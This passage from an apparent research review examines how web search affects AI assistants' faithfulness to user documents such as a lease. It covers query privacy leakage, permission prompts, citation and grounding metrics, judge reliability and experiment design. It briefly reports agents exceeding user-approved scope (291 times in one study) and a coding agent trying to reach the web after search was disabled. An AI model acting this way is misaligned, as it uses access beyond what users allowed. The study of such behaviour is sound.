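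The biggest difference is that the researchers could say which actions were wrong. Nobody asked the agent to call the airport, and the auditor was not supposed to get the invoice rows. But whether a search about the notice period is unwanted depends on what the tenant meant. Refusal rates for ordinary searches are probably toward the low end of the table, but this is a guess because no one has measured them.

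### What queries can disclose

Even if the final answer is perfect, the search queries used to produce it can disclose part of a document to the search engine's operator or to anyone else with access to the traffic or its logs.

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured this risk with 1,001 chains of questions about fictional companies. In each chain, a later question depends on the answer to an earlier one. Of these, 790 mix private company documents with web pages, 207 use only private documents and four use only the web. The researchers removed questions that a model could answer from general knowledge, so the agent had to find the documents.

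A second model played an observer who sees only the agent's web queries, in order. It never sees the documents, the agent's reasoning or the answers. The researchers looked for three kinds of leakage:

- **Intent leakage:** the observer can work out what the agent is researching.
- **Answer leakage:** the observer can answer a specific question about the private documents when someone asks it.
- **Full-information leakage:** the observer can state a true private fact without being given a question.

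Their main measure, privacy leakage, counts a run if the observer gets any private answer or fact at least partly right, but it leaves out intent.

In one example, the private files of a fictional grocery company, Lee's Market, show that its online traffic grew by 15% in 2020. The agent searches the web twice for the company's traffic growth that year, and neither query contains the figure. It then finds 15% in the files and moves on to a question that depends on it, so its third query looks for something else with a value of 15%. That query need not mention Lee's Market. An observer who sees all three queries can guess that 15% was the answer to the first two, and so learn the company's growth rate.

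Someone approving these queries one at a time could reasonably allow each one, because the first two contain no private figure and the percentage in the third could refer to anything. The tenant faces the same risk if one query names the apartment building and a later one asks how to leave before a lease ends. Together, those queries suggest that someone in that building plans to move out.

Telling the agent to protect private information had mixed results. Leakage fell from 9.7% to 1.9% for Gemma 4 31B and from 34.0% to 25.5% for the small model Qwen3-4B, but stayed at about 40% for StepFun-3.5-Flash. The instruction seemed to work mainly by making agents search less, not by changing how they worded their queries.

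Gurung and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B. When they rewarded it only for finding the right documents, the share of chains it answered entirely correctly rose from 48.7% to 59.3%, but leakage rose from 34.0% to 51.8%. They next added a penalty for revealing queries. Let *P*(*w*) be the probability, according to a trained classifier, that a batch of queries *w* leaks private information, and let *W* be that batch together with recent earlier ones. The training calculated two costs,

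*c*₁ = max(0, *P*(*w*) − 0.5),

*c*₂ = max(0, *P*(*W*) − max(*P*(*W* without *w*), 0.5)),

and penalized the model by whichever was larger. The first is the cost of what a batch reveals alone, and the second is the cost of what it adds to the earlier ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier gives the third Lee's Market query a probability of 0.1 by itself, the first two 0.4 and all three together 0.9. Then *c*₁ is 0 but *c*₂ is 0.4, so the model still pays a penalty.

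With both costs, leakage fell to 6.5% and accuracy rose to 58.1%. The trained model searched the web more often than the original, but named the company in 16.8% of its queries instead of 42.9%. With only *c*₁, leakage was 15.1%. The experiment tested training, not human approval, and a batch can contain several queries. But the result supports the idea that looking at each request separately misses part of what the requests reveal together.

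Software that removed the company's name and other names the agent had seen in the private documents, a simpler measure, also cut the untrained model's leakage from 34.0% to 11.6% with no loss of accuracy. The software could remove these names from a query before showing it to the user.

The absolute rates probably overstate the risk in everyday use. Gurung and colleagues deliberately chose web questions that tempt an agent to put private details in its queries, and their observer sees every query from a task with no other traffic mixed in. The 6.5% also depends on the observer. On a sample of 100 chains, Claude Opus 4.7 found private information in 14.3% of the trained model's runs and worked out what the agent was researching in 75.7%. Revealing the research topic alone could be serious for a company planning a secret merger.

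### What a useful prompt would show

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. A prompt such as "Allow web search?" would leave the tenant with the same problems, because it doesn't show what the lease already says, what the search is for or what it would disclose.

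Hossain and colleagues recommend that a prompt repeat the user's own restriction, show the exact action, state its combined effect with earlier steps, and let the user check the evidence. For the tenant in the District of Columbia, it might read:

> Clause 12 of your lease requires you to give 60 days' notice. I found nothing in the lease about whether the law allows this. May I search for "District of Columbia tenant notice to vacate maximum"? This would reveal that you live in the District of Columbia, but not your name, address or landlord. I haven't sent any searches yet. I would report the law separately from what your lease says.

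The tenant should be able to open clause 12 from the prompt and check that the assistant has read it correctly. If they wrote "Answer only from my lease", the prompt should quote that too, so that they know they are making an exception. A click can't ensure that the assistant reports the law separately as promised, so the assistant also needs the methods that keep answers faithful after a search.

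The system can't show every query in advance, because an agent chooses its next search partly from what it has just read. Asking before each search would bring back habituation. A better approach might be to let the tenant approve further searches about rental law in the District, as long as they include nothing else from the lease. If a query went beyond that limit, the system would ask again and show the new query alongside the earlier ones.

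*Options, Not Clicks* tested limited approvals of this kind for other actions. Participants chose "Always Allow" for 46.3% of decisions when the permission had a stated scope, compared with 13.3% when it covered everything a tool could do. In 50 recorded work sessions, agents went beyond what the user had originally approved 291 times. An unlimited "Always Allow" would have let all of them through, while the paper's system caught 278.

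Some searches don't need a permission prompt. When a tenant writes "Does DC law allow this clause?", they are clearly asking about the law, and the assistant can search for the statute without including anything private from the lease.

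## How is faithfulness to supplied documents measured?

Researchers who compare assistants over thousands of answers can't read everything themselves, so they usually have a judge model do most of the checking and then turn its verdicts into a score. The same answer about a lease can score 100% under one scoring rule and 63% under another.

### From an answer to a score

Many methods follow the steps of FActScore, a 2023 method for checking long answers, which Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) extend in *ConflictScore*:

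1. **Split the answer into claims.** Each claim should state one thing and make sense by itself. "It must be in writing and arrive 60 days before you leave" becomes two claims, both about the tenant's notice.
2. **Find the relevant passage.** The system looks for the part of the source that bears on the claim. If the source is short, the judge model can read all of it.
3. **Label the claim.** The judge decides whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it.
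4. **Compute the supported share.** If *s* claims are supported, *c* contradicted and *a* absent from the source, the score is *s* / (*s* + *c* + *a*).

The formula penalizes contradictions and additions equally. Telling the tenant "30 days" when the lease requires 60 carries the same penalty as adding a harmless tip about cleaning the oven, so it helps to report *c* and *a* separately.

Each step, including the judge's verdict, can also introduce errors. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) lists several for a system that summarizes documents claim by claim. The system may misread a passage, fill in the wrong name or date when rewriting a claim to stand alone, or match a quotation to the wrong place in the document. For example, a lease may mention "60 days" in both the notice clause and the clause about returning the deposit.

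The score depends on how finely an answer is split into claims. Suppose an answer says "You must give 60 days' written notice by certified mail," but the document requires only 60 days' written notice. The sentence scores 2/3 if it is split into three claims and 0/1 if it is treated as one. A judge that checks whole sentences may also miss the unsupported detail, which is why Guan's system checks each fact in a sentence.

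Tests also differ in how much inference they allow. Under a judge prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026), a sentence is unfaithful if it makes "unsupported inferences" or if the judge is in doubt. The "According to *P*" test of Rashkin and colleagues is more lenient because it allows conclusions an ordinary reader would draw. If a lease ends on August 31 and requires two months' notice, "tell your landlord by June 30" should pass the lenient test but might fail the strict one.

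### Eight claims about a lease

Suppose a tenant in the District of Columbia asks how much notice to give. The assistant reads the lease, searches the web and writes an answer with eight claims.

| Claim | Support | Origin given in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The notice period is 60 days | Lease | Lease |
| Notice must be in writing | Lease | Lease |
| Notice must go to the management office | Lease | Lease |
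| The original term ended on August 31 | Lease | Lease |
| The tenancy then continues month to month | Lease | Lease |
| The law caps notice at 30 days unless the lease promises longer notice of rent increases | Web | D.C. Code |
| Most landlords ask for 30 days | Web | Rental website |
| The tenant should use certified mail | Web | None |

The answer scores 8/8 against all the sources but 5/8 (62.5%) against the lease alone. It states the correct origin for seven of the eight claims (87.5%), because it correctly attributes all five lease claims and two of the three web claims.

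The 8/8 score doesn't measure how much of the answer came from the lease. An answer that used nothing from the lease and repeated a website's "30 days" could also get full marks, so the score can't detect displacement.

The 5/8 can, but the claim about the law, which may settle the tenant's question, lowers the score as much as the tip about certified mail does. The assistant could raise its score to 5/5 by leaving out everything from the web, including the law. That would be right if the tenant had written "Answer only from my lease", but otherwise it would make the answer worse.

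The 7/8 score is closest to what the tenant needs to check the answer, but it doesn't show that the one unmarked claim is the one the tenant is most likely to mistake for a term of the lease. A claim marked with the correct origin can also be false if the rental website is wrong about what most landlords ask for.

None of these scores would change if the answer left out something important. Suppose the lease promises only 30 days' notice of a rent increase, which under the D.C. rule means the landlord can't hold the tenant to 60 days. The answer doesn't mention that clause, but it would still score 8/8, 5/8 and 7/8.

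### Citations and coverage

Citation scores measure whether the links in an answer lead to support. As Wallat and colleagues describe the usual measures,

citation precision = citations that support their claims / all citations,

citation recall = claims with a supporting citation / all claims.

Suppose each of the seven claims with a stated origin has one citation, but the citation for the management office claim points to the wrong clause. Citation precision is 6/7, or 86%, and citation recall is 6/8, or 75%. The incorrect citation lowers both figures. The missing citation for certified mail lowers only recall, so an assistant could get perfect precision by citing just one claim that is easy to support.

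Unnecessary citations can also raise precision. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, someone asks how long a character was in a coma in the novel *The Choice*. The response cites three documents for the book's title, which was already in the question, but none for the coma's length, "three months".

Finding omissions requires a list of what the answer should have said. If *K* is the number of relevant facts in the documents and *k* is the number that the answer states correctly, then

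coverage = *k* / *K*.

If the only relevant facts are the five lease facts in the answer and the omitted rent-increase clause, coverage is 5/6, or 83%. That score is high even though the missing fact could decide the matter. One solution is to weight the facts by importance. In a separate FACTS test about images, Cheng and colleagues had people list the relevant facts for each question and mark the essential ones. A judge model can then check the list item by item. *AuthTrace* (2026) does this for retrieved passages, and counts a paraphrase as covering a piece of evidence if it keeps the key information.

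Answers that cover more don't necessarily have better citations. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal research reports, the correlation between coverage and citation trustworthiness was 0.68, but systems that gave richer legal evidence tended to have less trustworthy citations (−0.92). A report could also score well on trust by citing very little.

### Trustworthy coverage

Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, combines support and coverage in one figure. The paper defines citation precision and recall differently, by comparing the set of sources an answer cites, *C*, with the set it should have cited, *G*:

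citation precision = |*C* ∩ *G*| / |*C*|,

citation recall = |*C* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|,

faithfulness = cited claims that their sources support / all cited claims,

trustworthy coverage = faithfulness × citation recall.

Chaganti tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, running on a laptop. For each of 63 research papers, the model received the title and abstract as a question and wrote a short report with citations. *G* was the set of papers the original paper cited, 17.7 on average. Chaganti varied how much of each source the model saw and whether it had to find the sources itself or received the right ones.

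| Sources | Characters shown per source | Faithfulness | Citation recall | Trustworthy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by search | 400 | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.179 |
| Found by search | 1,500 | 0.581 | 0.396 | 0.222 |
| Supplied | 400 | 0.367 | 0.625 | 0.225 |
| Supplied | 1,500 | 0.580 | 0.604 | 0.328 |

The figures are averages over the tasks, so the last column isn't exactly the product of the two before it. Showing the model more of each source made its claims more faithful but didn't improve recall. The search had found only 43% of the right papers, and the model already cited more than 90% of those.

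At 400 characters, the reports with searched sources score higher than those with supplied sources on faithfulness alone, but lower on trustworthy coverage, which also depends on whether the model cited the right papers.

Even so, faithfulness ignores sentences without a citation, which made up between 51% and 64% of all sentences. Multiplying the two figures also doesn't ensure that the right sources support the claims. A report could cite every paper in *G* for claims those papers don't support, take its supported claims from other papers, and still score fairly well.

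For the tenant, *G* might contain just the lease and the statute. An answer that cites both has perfect citation recall even if it leaves out the rent-increase clause, because this measure counts sources rather than facts.

### When the lease doesn't say

An answer that makes no claims has a supported share of 0/0, so the standard score can't be used to judge whether the assistant was right to decline. The response "Your lease doesn't say" is faithful if the tenant asks whether the law allows the 60-day clause and tells the assistant to use only the lease, but it is false if the tenant asks for the notice period, which is on page nine.

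To score a refusal, researchers therefore need to know whether the documents contain the answer. This takes more work than checking a claim, because one passage can prove that a claim is supported, but someone has to read the whole lease to confirm that it doesn't mention something.

A test should report how often the assistant declines questions the documents can't answer and how often it answers the ones they can. An assistant that always declines gets 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. Because Xie and colleagues measured both, they could show that search improved one result and worsened the other.

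Some questions can be only partly answered from the supplied document. A response such as "Your lease requires 60 days, but it doesn't say whether the law allows that" answers one part and declines the other, so a scheme that labels the whole response either "answered" or "declined" will misrepresent it.

Published scores can also leave out refusals. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, told four models to reply "I don't know" if the passages didn't contain the answer. The models gave that reply 15% to 52% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions, and the main results cover only the remaining answers. Walters and colleagues similarly let models reply that they could not verify a claim and left those replies out of the accuracy figures. Excluding refusals suited both studies, but someone choosing an assistant would want to see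 the refusal rate next to the score.

### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding tests whether a model can write a long answer based on a supplied document. Google DeepMind (2024) first published it in December 2024, with 1,719 examples. Each contains a document, a request and an instruction to use only that document. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long and come from fields such as finance, medicine and law. The requests are meant not to require expert knowledge or logical reasoning, so the test would not cover working out whether a statute voids a lease clause.

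An answer counts as accurate only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. If each claim has an independent probability *p* of being supported, an answer with *n* claims passes with probability *pⁿ*, which is only 54% for *p* = 0.97 and *n* = 20. The tenant's eight-claim answer would fail, even though it includes the sources of two of its web claims.

Judge models also reject answers that are faithful but evasive. In one example from the paper, the question is why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" contains nothing false, but it gives no reasons, so the test counts it as inaccurate.

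In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a wider FACTS suite that includes the second version of the grounding test. Cheng and colleagues kept the original examples but revised the judge prompt and replaced the three judge models with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The final score averages the two judges' results. The table shows some of the scores published then, next to scores from the suite's separate web search test.

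| Model | Grounding | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 62.4% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 74.8% |

These models are now about a year old. The top score in the first version was 83.6%, but the judges changed, so the lower scores here don't show that models got worse.

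Models that were good at finding facts on the web were not always good at staying within a document. Gemini 3 Pro had the best search score but was less faithful to documents than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and o3 did well at search but badly at grounding. Each test gives the model only one kind of source, so neither measures how a model handles a document, such as a lease, together with search results.

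### Whether the cited passage produced the answer

All these scores compare finished text with sources, so they can't show how the model produced its citations. Wallat and colleagues consider a citation faithful only if the model used the cited passage. Because that is hard to observe, they added irrelevant text and checked whether the model still cited the same passage for the same answer, as it should if its citations are faithful.

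The researchers used Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to write answers with citations, to answer questions from five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase from the answer, usually two to four words, added it to a different passage and ran the model again. If the model cited the altered passage for the same statement, they took this as a sign that it had written the answer first and chosen the citation afterwards by matching words.

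The model cited the altered passage 57% of the time when that passage was relevant but previously uncited, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% when it came from a random document. These rates cover only the 63% to 70% of runs in which the old statement reappeared. The test was designed to provoke false citations in one model, so the 57% doesn't measure how often models add citations afterwards in normal use.

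Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and three search agents that other researchers had trained from it. In one run, the base model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

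They also added a control in which the altered passage appeared without the planted phrase. The effect of planting is

*A* = *P*(cites the passage | phrase planted) − *P*(cites the passage | phrase not planted).

For relevant but previously uncited passages, the base model's rate was 9% to 15% on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The three search agents, which had been trained with rewards for correct answers, showed no improvement.

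The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for something else. Without the planted phrase, the base model cited these passages somewhere in its answer every time, because the researchers had chosen passages it already cited. With the phrase, it cited them in 79% to 90% of cases. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the planted statement, they found an effect of 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues had no such control, so their 55% is hard to interpret.

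A more charitable explanation is that a model citing the passage may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the passage really does contain the phrase once the researchers have added it. Khan and Bhuyan did not check the affected answers by hand to see how often this was the case.

Wallat and colleagues suggest another test. If the relevant information in the cited document changes, the answer or its stated basis should change too. The tenant could edit a copy of the lease to require 45 days, start a new conversation and ask again. If the assistant still answers 60 days and cites the same clause, it didn't get the number from that clause.

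### When the sources disagree

An answer can have good support for every claim and still fail to mention that other sources contradict it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues' method addresses this by checking each claim against each document separately. Let *D*⁺ be the number of documents that support a claim at least in part, and *D*⁻ the number that contradict it. The method produces two scores, and lower is better for both:

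CS-C = claims with both supporting and contradicting documents / all claims,

CS-R = the average over all claims of *D*⁻ / (*D*⁺ + *D*⁻).

In the paper's example, each of six claims has at least one supporting document, so the answer's FActScore is a perfect 1.0. Four of the claims also have at least one document that contradicts them, which gives a CS-C of 0.67. The CS-R is 0.38.

The ratio can be misleading when one document should carry more weight. Suppose the tenant's lease says 60 days and 14 web pages say 30. If a judge treats them all as answers to the same question, "You must give 60 days' notice" has a CS-R of 14/15, or 0.93, while "You must give 30 days' notice" has a CS-R of 1/15, or 0.07. The answer that contradicts the lease gets the lower, better score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all documents as equally reliable.

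The claim "Your lease requires 60 days" should avoid the problem, because a website about other leases doesn't contradict it, but this depends on how the judge labels the claim. Liu and colleagues suspect that when a report says "A reports X; B reports Y", the method may still count each half as taking a side.

In one study, three models wrote short reports on 100 contested topics from passages that disagreed. Between 50% and 56% of the claims had evidence on both sides. Asking the models to hedge and acknowledge conflicts changed this share by less than two percentage points.

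Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, look more closely at how an answer handles conflicting sources. Their judge applies a series of checks in order and stops at the first failure. It first checks whether the main claim has a relevant citation, whether several sources support it and whether those sources are independent. It then checks whether the retrieved pages conflict and whether the answer acknowledges the conflict. If the answer does so, the judge also checks whether it attributes each view to its source and takes the sources' authority and dates into account.

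They applied this to 256 real answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent, all of which had passed an automatic check for correctness. The judge found that 85 of them (33.2%) cited several pages that did not provide independent support, and 32 (12.5%) missed a conflict. The true rate of missed conflicts may be higher, because the judge did not check for them in 112 answers that had already failed on another point. Of the 144 it did check, 22% missed one.

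Considering authority and dates helps with a lease only if the judge knows which questions the lease settles and which the statute does.

### How reliable are the judges?

Zhao and colleagues also built a benchmark of 1,160 answers to test judge models on these questions. Without special training, the models gave the correct label between 22% and 87% of the time. Extended reasoning didn't always help, and it lowered Gemma 4 31B's accuracy from 30% to 22%. A model with only 4 billion parameters reached 84% after the researchers trained it for the task.

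This is harder than deciding whether a passage supports a claim, because there are seven possible labels. But judges disagree about support too. When Chaganti had two judge models score the same 9,226 claims, both accepted just over half, but they agreed on only 74.9% of the claims. Raising the main judge's cutoff for the probability of support from 0.3 to 0.7 also lowered measured faithfulness from 0.67 to 0.49 for the reports with searched sources and 1,500 characters shown. Chaganti did not compare either judge with human readers.

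Cheng and colleagues made that comparison for FACTS Grounding, using 320 answers that people had rated. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that people rated 252 answers as grounded and 68 as ungrounded, and that the judges performed as follows.

| Judge | Grounded answers accepted | Ungrounded answers caught | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 of 252 | 33 of 68 | 75.9% |
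| GPT-5 | 183 of 252 | 46 of 68 | 71.6% |
| A judge that accepts everything | 252 of 252 | 0 of 68 | 78.8% |

Most of the answers were grounded, so a judge that accepted every answer would agree with people more often than either of the actual judges, even though it would catch no ungrounded answers. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose the judges with a measure that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded answers.

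Errors like these distort the final scores. If a model's true share of grounded answers is *p*, and a judge accepts a share *h* of grounded answers and *f* of ungrounded ones, the reported score is

*q* = *ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Averaged over the two judges, *h* is about 0.78 and *f* about 0.42. A model whose answers were all grounded would score about 78%, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% doesn't mean that a quarter of its answers were unfaithful. Correcting the published scores with this formula would be a mistake, because the error rates come from a small sample and probably vary from model to model, and those scores also count evasive answers as wrong.

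Judge models also tend to favor their own writing. Cheng and colleagues used judges from two companies to reduce this bias. Models from the same two companies took the top four places for grounding, though they may simply have been the best.

Researchers use people to catch judge models' mistakes. Walters and colleagues let a judge model pass a citation only if it could quote the supporting text from the page, and had a person make every negative decision that required judgment. Zhao and colleagues had experts read all 1,718 test answers whose intended labels a judge model had confirmed. The experts disagreed with the model on 332, nearly a fifth, and removed those from the benchmark.

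Human labels can be wrong too. Liu and colleagues examined 50 cases in which their method disagreed with the labels in existing datasets. They attributed 28 of the disagreements to errors in the labels, some of which were outdated and others wrong from the start.

For a test with leases, people could review every claim that the judge rejects and a random sample of those it accepts. Reviewing only the rejected claims would bias the result, because corrections could only raise the assistant's score.

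## How can a test isolate the effect of web search?

A tester can isolate the effect of web search by asking an assistant the same questions about the same documents with search off and again with search on, then comparing the two answers to each question. No published study seems to have done this with users' documents and measured whether the answers stayed faithful to them. Several studies come close, and their gaps help show what a proper test would need.

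### The nearest published comparisons

Pagadala and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of web search. In a small experiment, they gave agents the decisive passages, with and without a search tool. They scored whether the answers were correct, but not whether they were faithful to their sources.

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger paired comparison for an Icelandic service that answers the public's questions about the European Union. The system answered 287 questions once from an archive of expert-written articles and once from the web, and reviewers judged both answers to 179 of them. But the system never had both sources at once, so a web page could not displace anything in the archive. Each version also had its own prompt, which may account for some of the differences.

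Other tests combine documents with the web but have no condition with the documents alone. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) asks questions about nearly a century of U.S. Treasury Bulletins and reports results for models with no sources, with the web, and with both the bulletins and the web. Some errors came from wrong figures that agents found online. These may be cases of displacement, but the results don't show whether the same agents would have found the right figures with search off. In *DRBench* (2025), too, agents always have both the web and an invented company's files.

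*Don't Stop Early* (2026) and *HierSearch* (2025) test agents with the documents removed. HierSearch's score on one set of questions fell from 53.00 to 29.75 without its local search agent. These tests measure what documents add for an agent that has web search, but the tenant needs to know how web search affects an agent that has the lease.

### Four conditions

A full test would have four conditions.

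| Condition | What the assistant has | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | The documents, with search off | The starting level of fidelity |
| Search available | The documents and a search tool it may use | The total effect of making search available |
| Search after permission | The same, but it must ask before searching | The effect of the permission prompt |
| Irrelevant text | The documents and a search tool that returns text with no competing answer | Distraction, as opposed to conflict |

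The model, its instructions, the wording of the questions and the way the documents reach the model should stay the same throughout.

The last condition is needed because search results can lower fidelity either by offering a different answer or by adding text that distracts the model. Suppose fidelity is 90% with the documents alone, 86% with irrelevant text and 79.5% with real search results. Distraction would account for about 4 points of the drop, and the content of the web pages for the other 6.5. This assumes that the irrelevant text is as distracting as the real pages, so the two should be similar in length and subject.

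Pagadala and colleagues built such a control for their experiment without search. They took the documents that ranked highest for each question but did not support the answer, and dropped any that contained the right answer or the model's earlier wrong one. They then matched the length of this text to within 10% of the useful passages. For the tenant's question, the control text could come from web pages about deposits and repairs that never mention a notice period.

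In the permission condition, someone has to answer the assistant's requests to search. If the tester always approves, the condition only shows whether having to ask changes how the assistant behaves. It is better to have software approve or refuse each request at random. The approved and refused questions should then be about equally difficult, so comparing the answers shows how search affects them when the assistant wants to search. Testing whether people approve the right searches would take real users.

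The tester should also check the logs to confirm that search was off. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) disabled web search in the coding agent Codex, but another tool could still reach the web. The agent tried to use that tool in 15 of 8,424 runs, and the paper excluded all five blocks that contained those runs.

### Four types of question

The effect of search also depends on how the documents and the web are related.

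| Type | Example | Good answer with search available |
|---|---|---|
| Web agrees | The lease and the websites both give 30 days | The same answer as without search |
| Web disagrees | The lease gives 60 days and the websites give 30 | Reports 60 days as the lease's term |
| Documents silent | The lease doesn't say who pays for repainting | Says so, then gives the legal rule and its source |
| Documents outdated | The lease quotes a legal limit that has since changed | Reports the lease's figure and the current limit separately |

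If fidelity falls even when web results match the documents, a competing answer can't be the cause. Search can help on the questions that the documents don't answer. Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA*, which describes an earlier version of the Treasury test, estimates that about 13% of that version's questions require a web search.

Testing only one type could make search look either harmful or very useful, so results for each type should be reported separately. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) found a large difference between question types, although its models had no user documents. Across three small models, search raised accuracy by an average of 25.0 points on questions that required looking up an entry in the code's list of dangerous goods, but changed it by −0.3 points on multiple-choice questions.

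Each question should also make clear whether it is about the document or the world, so that reviewers can agree on what counts as a good answer.

### Documents the model can't know

A model may answer some questions correctly from memory without using the document. Databricks tried to remove such questions from its test. One required a statistical comparison of Treasury bond rates before and after the end of the Second World War. A model had memorized the historical rates and calculated the right result without opening the Treasury bulletins, so its answer would have wrongly appeared faithful to them in a fidelity test.

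Invented documents, like the company files in *DRBench*, prevent this because no model was trained on them. However, the web has no information about an invented company either, so search results can't easily contradict a fact about one. When a question needs web results that conflict with the document, it works better to alter a real document, for example by changing a lease's notice period to 45 days wherever it appears. The new value has to be plausible, since models are much less likely to accept an absurd one.

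Altered documents also allow a clean comparison. The tester makes two copies of the lease, one with 30 days and the other with 45, and uses the same question and web pages with both. The web pages match the first copy and contradict the second, and nothing else differs.

The tester can also ask every question once without documents or search, and set aside any that the model answers correctly.

### Saving the web results

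Live search results change from day to day, so two models tested a week apart may read different pages. The tester can avoid this by saving the results once and replaying them. Walters and colleagues saved ten results for each of 223 facts and gave every model the same list. If the page with the right answer wasn't among the top ten, they inserted it, so every model had a chance to open it. A test of displacement should likewise always include the page that contradicts the document.

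A fixed list may not suit an agent that writes several different queries. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) includes an option that instead uses a fixed collection of Wikipedia and other web pages. The agent can search the collection with any query, through a tool still called "web_search". A second tool opens only pages that the search has already returned, and the agent can't fetch anything from the live web.

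But replaying saved search results can change how a model behaves. GPT-5.6 Luna opened no page in over half of the runs with its own web search, but in only 9.9% of the runs in which Walters and colleagues gave it saved results. Saved results are best for comparing conditions fairly. A smaller set of live runs can then show whether the product people use behaves the same way.

### Counting displaced answers

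The displacement rate is

*D* / *F*,

where *F* is the number of questions that the assistant answers faithfully with the documents alone. *D* is the number of those for which, once search is available, an answer from the web replaces the one in the documents. It resembles the override rate that Yang and colleagues used, except that it starts from what the assistant could answer from a document, not from memory.

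Suppose a test has 200 questions that the documents answer. With search off, the assistant answers 180 faithfully. With search available, 27 of those answers become unfaithful, and 6 of the other 20 become faithful. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Faithful with search | Unfaithful with search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faithful without search** | 153 | 27 | 180 |
| **Unfaithful without search** | 6 | 14 | 20 |
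| **Total** | 159 | 41 | 200 |

Fidelity falls from 180/200 (90%) to 159/200 (79.5%). Of the 180 answers that were faithful, 27 become unfaithful, so the displacement rate is at most 27/180, or 15%. It may be lower, because answers can become unfaithful in other ways. If a reviewer finds that 16 of the 27 give the web's figure, five blend the two figures, four leave out a condition and two are unfinished, the displacement rate is 16/180, or 8.9%.

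Some answers would have changed even without search, because a model can answer the same question differently on two attempts. The 180 questions probably include some that the assistant answered faithfully by luck the first time. Running the documents-only condition again gives a rough estimate of how many. If five of the 180 answers become unfaithful in the second run, around five of the 27 losses may also be ordinary variation.

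*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) uses repeated runs in this way to judge changes to the software around a model. Claude Opus 5 passed 35 or 36 of 45 tasks in each of three runs with identical settings. It passed 34 with a version of the software from a year earlier, but that difference is too small to show that the older version was worse.

### Testing whether the difference is due to chance

McNemar's test is designed for paired yes-or-no results like these. It uses only the questions whose result changed. If *b* is the number that got worse and *c* the number that got better, then

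χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (|27 − 6| − 1)² / (27 + 6) = 400/33 ≈ 12.1.

The other 167 questions came out the same way both times, so they don't favor either condition. If search had no effect on fidelity, each of the 33 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and we would expect about 16 or 17 in each direction. The test measures how far the actual split of 27 to 6 is from an even one. Subtracting 1 is the continuity correction, which makes the test slightly more conservative.

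If search had no effect, χ² would exceed 3.84 in about 5% of tests and 12.1 in about one in 2,000. Search therefore very probably lowered fidelity in this example. The size of the effect is less certain, since the 95% confidence interval for the 10.5-point fall is about 5 to 16 points.

Einarsson and colleagues used the same test. Of the questions that only one source answered, web search answered 82 and the archive answered 8. Chance would very rarely produce a split this uneven.

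McNemar's test assumes that the questions are independent. If all 200 came from four leases, one confusing clause could affect many answers, and the result would look more certain than it is. Using more documents with fewer questions about each reduces this problem.

### Keeping the runs without a search

An assistant that can search won't always do so. Leaving out the runs in which it never searched would distort the comparison, even though search can't have affected them.

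Suppose the assistant searched on 120 of the 200 questions, and all 33 changes were among them.

| | Questions | Faithful with search off | Faithful with search available |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assistant searched** | 120 | 102 (85%) | 81 (67.5%) |
| **Assistant didn't search** | 80 | 78 (97.5%) | 78 (97.5%) |
| **All questions** | 200 | 180 (90%) | 159 (79.5%) |

When search is available, fidelity is 30 points lower in runs where the assistant searches than in runs where it doesn't. But the assistant tended to search on questions that were already harder for it, which accounts for 12.5 of those points. Amani and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real prompts, where models generally gave worse answers to the prompts on which they searched than to the others, even with the help of the search.

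The fall of 10.5 points across all 200 questions measures the effect of turning search on. The fall of 17.5 points on the 120 questions is also worth reporting, but it doesn't reflect how often an assistant searches, so an assistant that searches only when it needs to would get no credit for doing so. Dropping the other 80 questions would also raise the upper limit on displacement from 15% to 26% (27/102).

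Dropping unanswered questions can reverse a result. Einarsson and colleagues' reviewers judged web answers publishable with minor edits 67.3% of the time, compared with 52.4% for answers from the archive. When the researchers counted only answers that addressed the question, the archive led by 87% to 72%. The archive had nothing on many of the questions, and the system's response usually stated this. The second comparison measures the quality of archive answers when the material was available, but not how often the archive could answer a question.

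### Why accuracy needs its own score

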